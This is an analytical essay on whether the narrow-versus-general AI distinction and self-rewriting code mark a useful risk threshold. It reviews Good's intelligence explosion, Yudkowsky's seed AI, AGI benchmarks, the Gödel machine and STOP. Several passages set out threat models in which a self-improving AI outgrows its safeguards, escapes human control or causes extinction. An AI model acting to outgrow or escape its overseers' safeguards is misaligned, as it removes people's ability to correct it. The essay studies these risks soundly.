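# Narrow AI, general AI and self-rewriting code: is the distinction a useful line for assessing risk?

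## The claim and the two distinctions inside it

Narrow AI is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as steering a car or playing Go. General AI is a system that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of cognitive tasks, though people disagree about how wide the range has to be. A common claim is that narrow AI carries limited risks, of the sort societies already handle with safety rules and insurance. On this view, general AI that can rewrite its own code belongs to a different class of danger, because it could make itself more and more capable until nobody could control it. If the claim is right, governments and companies have a fairly simple way to decide where to be careful.

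### Pinker, Musk and the self-driving car

The first half of the claim had a well-known public airing in February 2018. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, was a guest on a *Wired* podcast. *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future* (Schilling, 2018) reports that he thought fears about AI were as overblown as those about the Y2K bug, a date fault that many people had expected to crash computers at the start of 2000. Pinker said that if Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, were serious about his frequent warnings about AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) reports that Pinker added that Musk plainly did not worry about his cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks" and mow people down.

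Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that Pinker did not understand the difference between "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" and general AI. He gave two reasons for distinguishing them, that general AI has "a million times more compute power" and that it has "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, so that a system can pick the action with the best expected score. Musk did not explain in the tweet what "open-ended" meant. The natural reading is that the goal has no end point, whereas a car's job is over when the passenger arrives.

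Schilling, a professor of management, instead took him to mean that narrow programs can get better at their task but "do not get to change their objective". Having an open-ended objective is different from being able to change it. A trading program with the goal of making as much money as possible has an open-ended objective but can't alter it.

Musk does not give self-rewriting as a reason, and neither of the reasons he gives implies it. A system could use a million times the computing power of a car, pursue a goal without end, and never change its own code.

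Two weeks later Musk put the claim more fully at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival and conference in Austin, Texas. "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk," he said, as quoted by Syrmopoulos in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*. He expected it to bring dislocation, lost jobs and "better weaponry", but attributed the species-level risk to "digital super-intelligence". Even by Musk's account, then, narrow AI could do a great deal of harm short of human extinction. Morris, who thought Pinker's remark silly, mentioned in the same article that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expected limited AI systems for hacking and social manipulation within a few years.

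The second half of the claim appears in the festival's magazine. In *Our Last Innovation*, Preliasco (2018) asks what would happen if developers turned machine learning from narrow tasks such as driving to general problem solving. A system that did this much better than people would be a superintelligence, Preliasco writes, and "it could then improve itself further". Within two sentences, Preliasco moves from narrow AI to general AI to self-improvement, an inference that was already more than fifty years old.

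### From Good's designer to Yudkowsky's seed

Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, described a mechanism for it in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up three sentences. Written out as premises and conclusions, it runs roughly as follows:

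1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

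Many quotations leave out the condition Good attached to the last line, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. A book extract on Bookmate, an e-book service, preserves the fuller wording. So Good raised the worry about control from the start, though only as a proviso.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reasoning missing between line 3 and line 4. In *The Singularity* (2010), he reasons that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any machine humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

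Chalmers then restates the argument with three grades of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is that there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after; so there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so this version does not depend on a sudden leap. Good, by contrast, had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of inclination, or people actively preventing it. Chalmers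 grants that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Whether the conclusion follows depends on rates of return on research, which need separate treatment.

Good's argument uses little of the common claim. Nothing in the five lines requires a machine to rewrite itself. Each machine designs another machine, and in Good's abstract ultraintelligent machines likewise design all the later ones, so the first machine could remain unchanged.

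Good's argument also depends less on generality than it seems to. His definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, but the argument uses only one, the design of machines. A machine that was better than every engineer at designing AI but could not follow the plot of a novel would start the same sequence. Designing AI draws on mathematics, programming, planning experiments and much else, so any machine good enough at it may well have to be fairly general anyway. That is a guess about how abilities are related, however, and not part of the argument's logic.

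Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, made self-rewriting central to the claim. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The AI repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build new infrastructure through nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's seed AI is a single system working on itself, unlike Good's chain of designers, in which each makes the next.

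He did not offer this as a warning. He was answering someone who had dismissed talk of seed AI as a "nemesis of humanity", and he wrote that he certainly was not worrying about that either. Two years later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) made the connection with danger explicit. He argued that self-improvement, together with more and faster hardware, might carry an AI far past the human level very quickly. Safety measures therefore could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, since such measures might work for a while and then fail utterly. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain such an AI by force. His argument is close to the modern idea that self-rewriting AI poses a different class of danger, because a safeguard that works on today's system gives no assurance about what the system turns itself into.

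Later work includes both Good's chain and Yudkowsky's single system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace a line from Good through seed AI to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. This process, in which an AI system repeatedly builds its successor or a better version of itself without needing a human, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

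### Two properties, four combinations

The popular form of the idea combines generality and self-rewriting. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by "recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention". Because this definition includes generality, it settles in advance whether a seed AI has to be general.

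Yudkowsky himself was more careful, treating the link between general intelligence and self-rewriting as a judgement about the best way to build AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) calls general intelligence a prerequisite for seed AI and expects no easy route by which an unintelligent program bootstraps itself into an intelligent one. But he also writes that "in theory, general cognition might not be required", because evolution produced intelligence without having any. This disturbed him because he could not see how to give such a process anything like human morals. He also suggests that an AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human eyesight, might program better than people before it matched their general intelligence.

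Some basic terms make it easier to separate the two distinctions in present-day systems. A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers. *Training* sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly so that the outputs score better on examples or tasks. A *scaffold* is the ordinary software around a model: its prompts, tools and memory, and the code that runs it. An *agent* is a model inside a scaffold that lets it take many steps towards a goal, for instance by running a program and using the result to select the next step.

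"Rewriting its own code" can refer to changes in several of these parts. *Self-modification* here means any lasting change that a system makes to its own scaffold, weights, training code or design. Narrow and general systems can each be self-modifying or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Does not modify itself | Modifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A protein-design model | A program-search system that improves its own search code |
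| **General** | A chatbot with fixed weights | An agent that edits its own scaffold or trains a successor |

The protein-design model proposes chains of amino acids that should fold into a shape its user wants. It does nothing else, and using it doesn't change its weights. The chatbot can discuss tax law, debug a program and translate a poem, so it is general by most everyday standards, but conversations don't change its weights either. Only the developer changes them, by training the model further.

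The program-search system looks for better programs for one kind of problem, and it also runs the search on its own search routine. Programs that modify parts of themselves are not new. Yudkowsky credits EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built by the early 1980s, with "self-modifying decomposable heuristics" (rules of thumb that could operate on themselves). He thought its results were significant, though the reports may have exaggerated them somewhat, and he noted that later AI projects hardly reused the design. Nobody would call EURISKO a general AI in the sense of the common claim. The polymorphic computer virus is an even clearer case, since it rewrites its own code without necessarily getting better at anything. Zhang and colleagues cite it as the lowest level in an existing classification of self-improving systems.

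As examples of the agent, Zhang and colleagues cite research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of its own scaffold. These systems still need tests written by people to tell which changes are improvements. An agent that trains a successor may itself remain unchanged, so the word "self" applies only loosely, but it belongs in the same cell because Good's argument is entirely about successors.

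So either property can occur without the other. Researchers could see this before there were good examples of either. In *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*, a Motherboard essay that predates modern chatbots, a graduate researcher in AI listed them as separate missing abilities: AI that carries what it has learned from one task to another was "in its infancy", and AI that improves its own programming was further off still. Chatbots have since gained much of that breadth, but they don't change their own weights.

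The two distinctions are independent but still related. A model that is good at many things is usually good at programming, and a scaffold is a program. A developer may need to do little more than let a chatbot edit the files that run it to move it into the right-hand column. This changes the model's permissions but not its abilities, which makes it hard to classify models once and for all.

The common claim compares the protein-design model with the self-modifying agent, which are in opposite corners of the table, and leaves the other corners unclassified. If generality is the source of the danger, the chatbot belongs with the agent and self-rewriting is secondary. If self-modification is the source, the program-search system belongs with the agent, however narrow it is. A defender of the claim can answer that the danger requires both, because breadth lets a system act in any domain and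 self-modification lets it outgrow its safeguards. This position is coherent, but it requires evidence that the combination is much worse than either property alone. Comparing the protein-design model with the agent can't provide that evidence, because they differ in both properties.

### What a useful line has to do

A regulator who must decide which systems need a licence, or a company that must decide when to add safeguards, cannot work with a contrast between extreme cases. They need a line, and for that purpose a good one passes four tests:

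- It separates greater from lesser danger, so that the systems beyond it really are the more dangerous ones.
- People can observe when a system crosses it, by inspection or measurement, without having to guess at what the system might become.
- Systems cross it late enough that ordinary software stays on the near side.
- People see the crossing early enough to do something about it.

Good's ultraintelligent machine would make a poor line by these standards. It excludes ordinary software and, if Good was right, marks an enormous difference in danger. But a regulator who waits until a machine surpasses every human at everything will act too late, because the machine may have surpassed the best human designers of AI some time earlier.

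Drawing the line at any lasting self-modification has the opposite fault, because it catches a great deal of harmless software. Schilling's examples of narrow AI include a voice assistant that gets better at understanding its owner's commands, and it would cross this line if it learned by updating its own weights. The line does give plenty of warning, and engineers can often find a system's permission to modify itself in its code. Moving the line to catch trouble sooner tends to include more harmless software, and moving it to exclude that software leaves less time to respond.

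## How generality is defined and measured

To apply the distinction between narrow and general AI, a regulator has to know how many tasks a system must be able to do, and how well, to count as general. It also matters whether generality is something a system either has or lacks, or a matter of degree.

### Weak and strong AI are a different pair

Many writers use "weak AI" and "strong AI" as other names for narrow and general AI, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms in 1980 for two views about computers and minds. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program would really have a mind and understand things. Searle rejected strong AI, but his argument doesn't concern how many tasks a machine can do, so someone could accept all of it and still expect a program without a mind to take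 over every office job.

Even specialists sometimes use "strong" AI, a term for machines that understand, to mean general AI. Legg and Veness (2011) do so in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Anyone judging risk should distinguish generality from understanding, because a program that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not it understands anything. Most researchers who define generality therefore look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, argues for this approach. An early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) required machines to rival the human brain in complexity, but the paper points out that transformers, the kind of neural network inside modern chatbots, perform well without learning as people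 do.

The training task is also a poor guide to a system's generality. Developers first train a language model on the single task of predicting the next word of a text, which sounds as narrow as chess. In Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because doing it well requires knowing a great deal about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

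Some of the older proposals were pass-or-fail tests. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes two of them. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suggested testing whether a robot could enrol at a university, take classes like any other student and get a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested testing whether machines could do the jobs that people are paid to do. Both tests are easy to understand, but a machine that passes either has already been very capable for some time. Researchers have since tried to measure generality in machines that are still short of that level.

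### Universal intelligence

The most abstract measure comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had earlier worked out a theory of the ideal learning agent. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

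- π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess against a particular opponent is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
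- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. An agent therefore can't score well by mastering one complicated environment. Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but its total score is very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments.

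The formula gives every agent a score but sets no threshold between narrow and general. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness therefore approximated it by testing agents on randomly sampled programs. The length of the shortest description, K, also depends on the programming language used to write it.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights also pose a more practical problem for assessing risk. A bank's computer network or a virology laboratory takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so the formula gives almost no weight to the places where a capable system could do the most harm.

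### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to counting skills at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited patience for writing rules, can produce a system with high skill at any number of tasks that still copes badly with anything new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out some weighting terms, the idea is:

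intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system has before it meets the task, and experience is its practice at the task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the system is tested on situations unlike those it has practised on. Two equally skilled systems can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice as the other.

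ARC Prize, an organisation that runs benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. About 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

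Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% within a few months. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With that second software and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

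ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. The benchmark also doesn't fully match Chollet's definition, because counting actions measures only the experience a player gets inside the game, and Astra already had priors drawn from a vast amount of text. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar complaint in Musser's article, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, which reduces the advantage of training on so much text but may not remove it.

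### Levels and scores

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework separates performance from breadth. Its grid has two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance. The lowest level of AI, "Emerging", is about that of an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the higher levels in the general column by comparing systems with skilled adults across most tasks. "Competent" requires the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI. The chatbots of 2024 are in the general column, but only as Emerging AGI.

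Separating the two dimensions clears up much confusion. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The grid is less helpful on breadth because it offers only two options. A coding assistant that also does mathematics and edits reports is broader than AlphaGo but may fall well short of "most tasks". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this either-or treatment and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

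A definition based on "most tasks" also needs a list of tasks. Google DeepMind has since taken up that problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, and says that existing benchmarks neither cover the full breadth of human thinking nor compare machines with people rigorously.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by giving people many tests and finding which abilities go together. The framework has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. It leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge. People assess a model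 by hand on a large set of described tasks, and can add better tests as these appear. The two models in the original paper scored as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
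| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the published table. The 57% is GPT-5's score as of October 2025 and a poor estimate of how far the models of late 2026 are from the full score.

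The equal weights have drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that gets 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories. It still collects nine points for speed, though it is doubtful whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects to the averaging because great strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. If the assessors used a geometric mean, multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, the zero for memory storage would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero, the same as GPT-4's.

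Memory storage also connects generality with self-modification. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as the ability to keep learning new information, and a system that keeps what it learns must make some lasting change to its weights or to the memory in its scaffold. By their definition, a chatbot with fixed weights and no lasting memory can't be an AGI, however clever it is. The framework is much vaguer about independence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework omits autonomous action and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model that can carry out every step of a cyberattack when asked could get the same score as one that would plan and run the attack without further prompting.

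### What Hassabis and Legg mean by AGI

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala's October 2026 article *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His "Einstein Test" would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the version described by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, the system would be given only knowledge from before 1901 and would have to produce the results of Einstein's 1905 papers. Both versions test for original thinking. 程 also reports that Hassabis regards high scores on the industry's fixed benchmarks as optimisation for narrow tasks.

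When Google DeepMind launched a think tank in September 2026, its directors described AGI as near but acknowledged that the technology still lacked consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026).

Hardly any human could pass the Einstein Test. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them must be measuring something else. That is a good objection to using the test as a definition, but the test can still serve as evidence, since a machine that passed would be remarkable whatever its failures elsewhere.

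The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that Legg sets two thresholds for AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Superintelligence exceeds full AGI. Legg's proposed test has two stages. The system must first pass a large collection of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then spend months looking for a weak point, and it passes if they find none.

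Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg has made AGI easier to achieve by subtly redefining it. Legg had written a post defining AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus says this differs from what the two of them had publicly discussed the year before. Whether or not Legg changed his definition, he and Hassabis, who co-founded the same laboratory, now use "AGI" for quite different achievements. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after minimal AGI.

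### A chess engine and GPT-6 Astra

Stockfish and GPT-6 Astra make a good test of these definitions. Stockfish is a free chess program far stronger than any human player. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, and although it is no longer the company's newest model, it set off the latest argument about whether AGI exists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither defined the term.

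| Definition | Stockfish | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low, for the same reason as Deep Blue | Much higher, but nobody can compute the number |
| Chollet | Near zero: it cannot learn a new skill | High on ARC-AGI-3, though ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
| *Levels of AGI* | Superhuman, narrow | General, and at least Emerging; the exact level depends on the list of tasks |
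| Hendrycks and colleagues | About zero | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 |
| Hassabis | Not AGI | Not AGI: in October 2026 he still expected it in two to three years |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not AGI | Undecided without the months-long search for weak points |

All six definitions class Stockfish as narrow, but they rate its strength differently. It is at the top of one scale and the bottom of three others, because only the DeepMind grid gives credit for great skill at a narrow task. The disagreement over Astra is more serious. The DeepMind grid classes it as general, along with its predecessors from 2023 and 2024, while by Hassabis's standard it is not general yet. A rule that applied to "general AI" without defining the term would either have covered chatbots for years or cover nothing yet.

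### Why uneven ability spoils a single cut-off

People who are good at advanced mathematics can nearly always do simple office work too, but an AI system's skill at one is a much less reliable guide to its skill at the other. According to OpenAI results listed by AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages can't be compared directly because the tests differ in difficulty. Scores within the ARC-AGI series are easier to compare because one organisation designed the series to track one kind of ability. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in November 2026, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third.

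Researchers call an uneven profile of scores "jagged", and it makes any single threshold arbitrary. If a regulator set the threshold at 50%, whether GPT-5 crossed it would depend on how the regulator combined the model's ten domain scores. GPT-5 would cross it on its average, which is 57%, or if one strong domain were enough, because it has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It would fall short if every domain had to reach 50%, because it scored zero in one.

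An average score across domains is probably the wrong measure of danger. A model's ability to break into computers doesn't depend on whether it can keep time with music, which is part of the auditory domain. A system could have expert skill in one dangerous area and still miss the threshold for generality because of unrelated weaknesses. A high score wouldn't by itself make a system unusually dangerous, either. Full marks on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues describe a well-educated adult, and many people already have that level of ability. Such a system would be more dangerous than a person because its owner could run thousands of copies at once, which the score doesn't measure.

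Weak points are also easier to patch in software than in people. Reynolds notes that many models make up for their missing long-term memory with very long inputs or a searchable external store. Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the test software, with no change to the model. A developer could move a system over a cut-off, or keep it under, by choosing what software to run around the model.

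All this favours treating generality as a matter of degree, but there is still a serious argument for an underlying difference in kind. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language makes the range of tasks a model can be given open-ended, which no number of extra board games would do for Stockfish. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also jumped. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so there is little middle ground between failure and competence. But this happens one game at a time, and a score on a set of games can jump without a similar jump in the model's other abilities. Nobody yet has a way to tell when a system has crossed a threshold into generality, if one exists.

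### Superintelligence, or AGI as a rough marker

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would rather not argue about AGI. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says the answer is yes or no depending on what the person asking has in mind. They accept that humans have some "spark of generality" that chimpanzees lack. They don't know whether AI can acquire it through scale alone or needs one or more new inventions. They compare the first possibility to the human brain, which is roughly a chimpanzee's brain made three or four times larger.

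They consider superintelligence the more important distinction. They call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the most capable individual humans at solving problems and finding out what is true, even if people still do better at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so much more capable that neither individuals nor whole groups of people can compete with it in any area of practical importance. They focus on this level because the danger they foresee comes from AI surpassing humanity and pursuing its own goals. On that view, it doesn't matter whether today's chatbots count as general.

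This is a reasonable way to choose what to worry about most. It doesn't give regulators a better line, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think AI could cause human extinction before it became superintelligent. Waiting for superintelligence would have the same fault as waiting for Good's ultraintelligent machine.

There is a modest case for keeping the term "AGI", some of which appears in the supplement. Nobody can name the day computers began to play chess at a human level, but they were clearly past that point by the time they could easily beat the world champion. People can still use a blurred boundary to judge roughly where they are. The human range is also a sensible place to put that boundary, even if Goertzel is right, in Musser's article, that the human level is "an arbitrary point" on the scale of possible intelligence. Workplaces, examinations and security checks are all designed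 for participants with roughly human abilities, and they come under strain as machines approach that range across many tasks at once.

A government can use a marker of this sort to judge when to start preparing, but not to decide whether a particular company needs a licence, and lawmakers have had to write their own definitions of general-purpose AI. The term "AGI" is losing precision even in ordinary discussion. Agüera y Arcas says that many people now use it to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious, which was Searle's question.

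## What "rewriting its own code" means in real systems

A conventional program consists of instructions that people wrote, so a program that could rewrite its own code could in principle change everything about itself. Most of a chatbot's ability comes instead from its weights. The weights sit among several layers of ordinary software, and a system may be able to change one layer without changing the others. The significance of a particular case of self-rewriting depends on which layer changes, who or what approves the change, and whether the change makes the system better at finding the next improvement.

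| Layer | What changes | What usually approves the change | Does it help later rounds of improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | Text and saved skills that the model reads | The model itself, or a test | A little, and the gains soon flatten |
| Scaffold | Tools and the code that runs the agent | A score on a set of test tasks | Yes, if the agent's job is programming |
| Code that trains or runs models | Training software, data-centre software, chip designs | An automatic score, then engineers | Yes, but only through the next model |
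| Weights | The numbers inside the model | A reward or test score chosen by developers | Sometimes |
| Architecture | The layout of the network | Developers, after trial training runs | Yes, through a newly trained model |
| Successor | Everything | Developers | Yes; this is Good's chain of designers |

### The Gödel machine

The most thorough self-rewriting system, the Gödel machine, exists only on paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it two sub-programs, one that deals with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Typically, the utility is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life. The machine then works like this:

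1. The first sub-program gets on with its task while the proof searcher runs alongside.
2. The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with a proof of some statement about it.
3. It continues until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
4. The machine makes that rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

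Step 3 requires a proof that rewriting now is better than waiting, because a machine that leaves its code alone goes on searching and may find a better rewrite. The proof also has to account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible, so Schmidhuber needs no separate mechanism for improving how the machine improves itself. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one.

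Nothing in the design makes the machine pursue intelligence for its own sake. Schmidhuber notes that if the environment rewards endless repetition of a single action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that software would only slow it down.

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to skip improvements that it couldn't prove were beneficial. The difficulty is more basic with language models, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new search tool will make a chatbot better at repairing software. Later researchers kept the self-rewriting but replaced proofs with tests.

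### Prompts, memory and the Self-Taught Optimizer

The shallowest changes affect only the text that a model reads. In methods called Self-Refine and Reflexion, a model criticises its own answer in writing and then tries again. This is self-modification only if the system saves something that outlasts the conversation, such as a prompt or a skill. According to Zhang and colleagues, who classify self-improving systems by layer, the gains from Self-Refine level off after a few rounds, and models with no outside feedback often make their reasoning worse by revising it. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure in which the system suggests edits to its stored material and keeps only those that pass a test or that a reviewer approves.

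The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, works one layer down, on the scaffold. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring that code, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Since an improver is itself a piece of code, the researchers could score improvers too:

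û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, s is the starting solution to a task, and u is the task's scoring function. An improver gets a high score, û, if the solutions it produces get high scores. In each round, the current improver works on its own source code and tries to raise û:

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to I(t−1), with û as the score

In the main test, the program saw labelled strings of ten bits and had to predict the labels of new ones. Each label showed whether certain bits in the string added up to an odd or even number, but the program wasn't told which bits counted, and some of the labels it saw were wrong. Average accuracy rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

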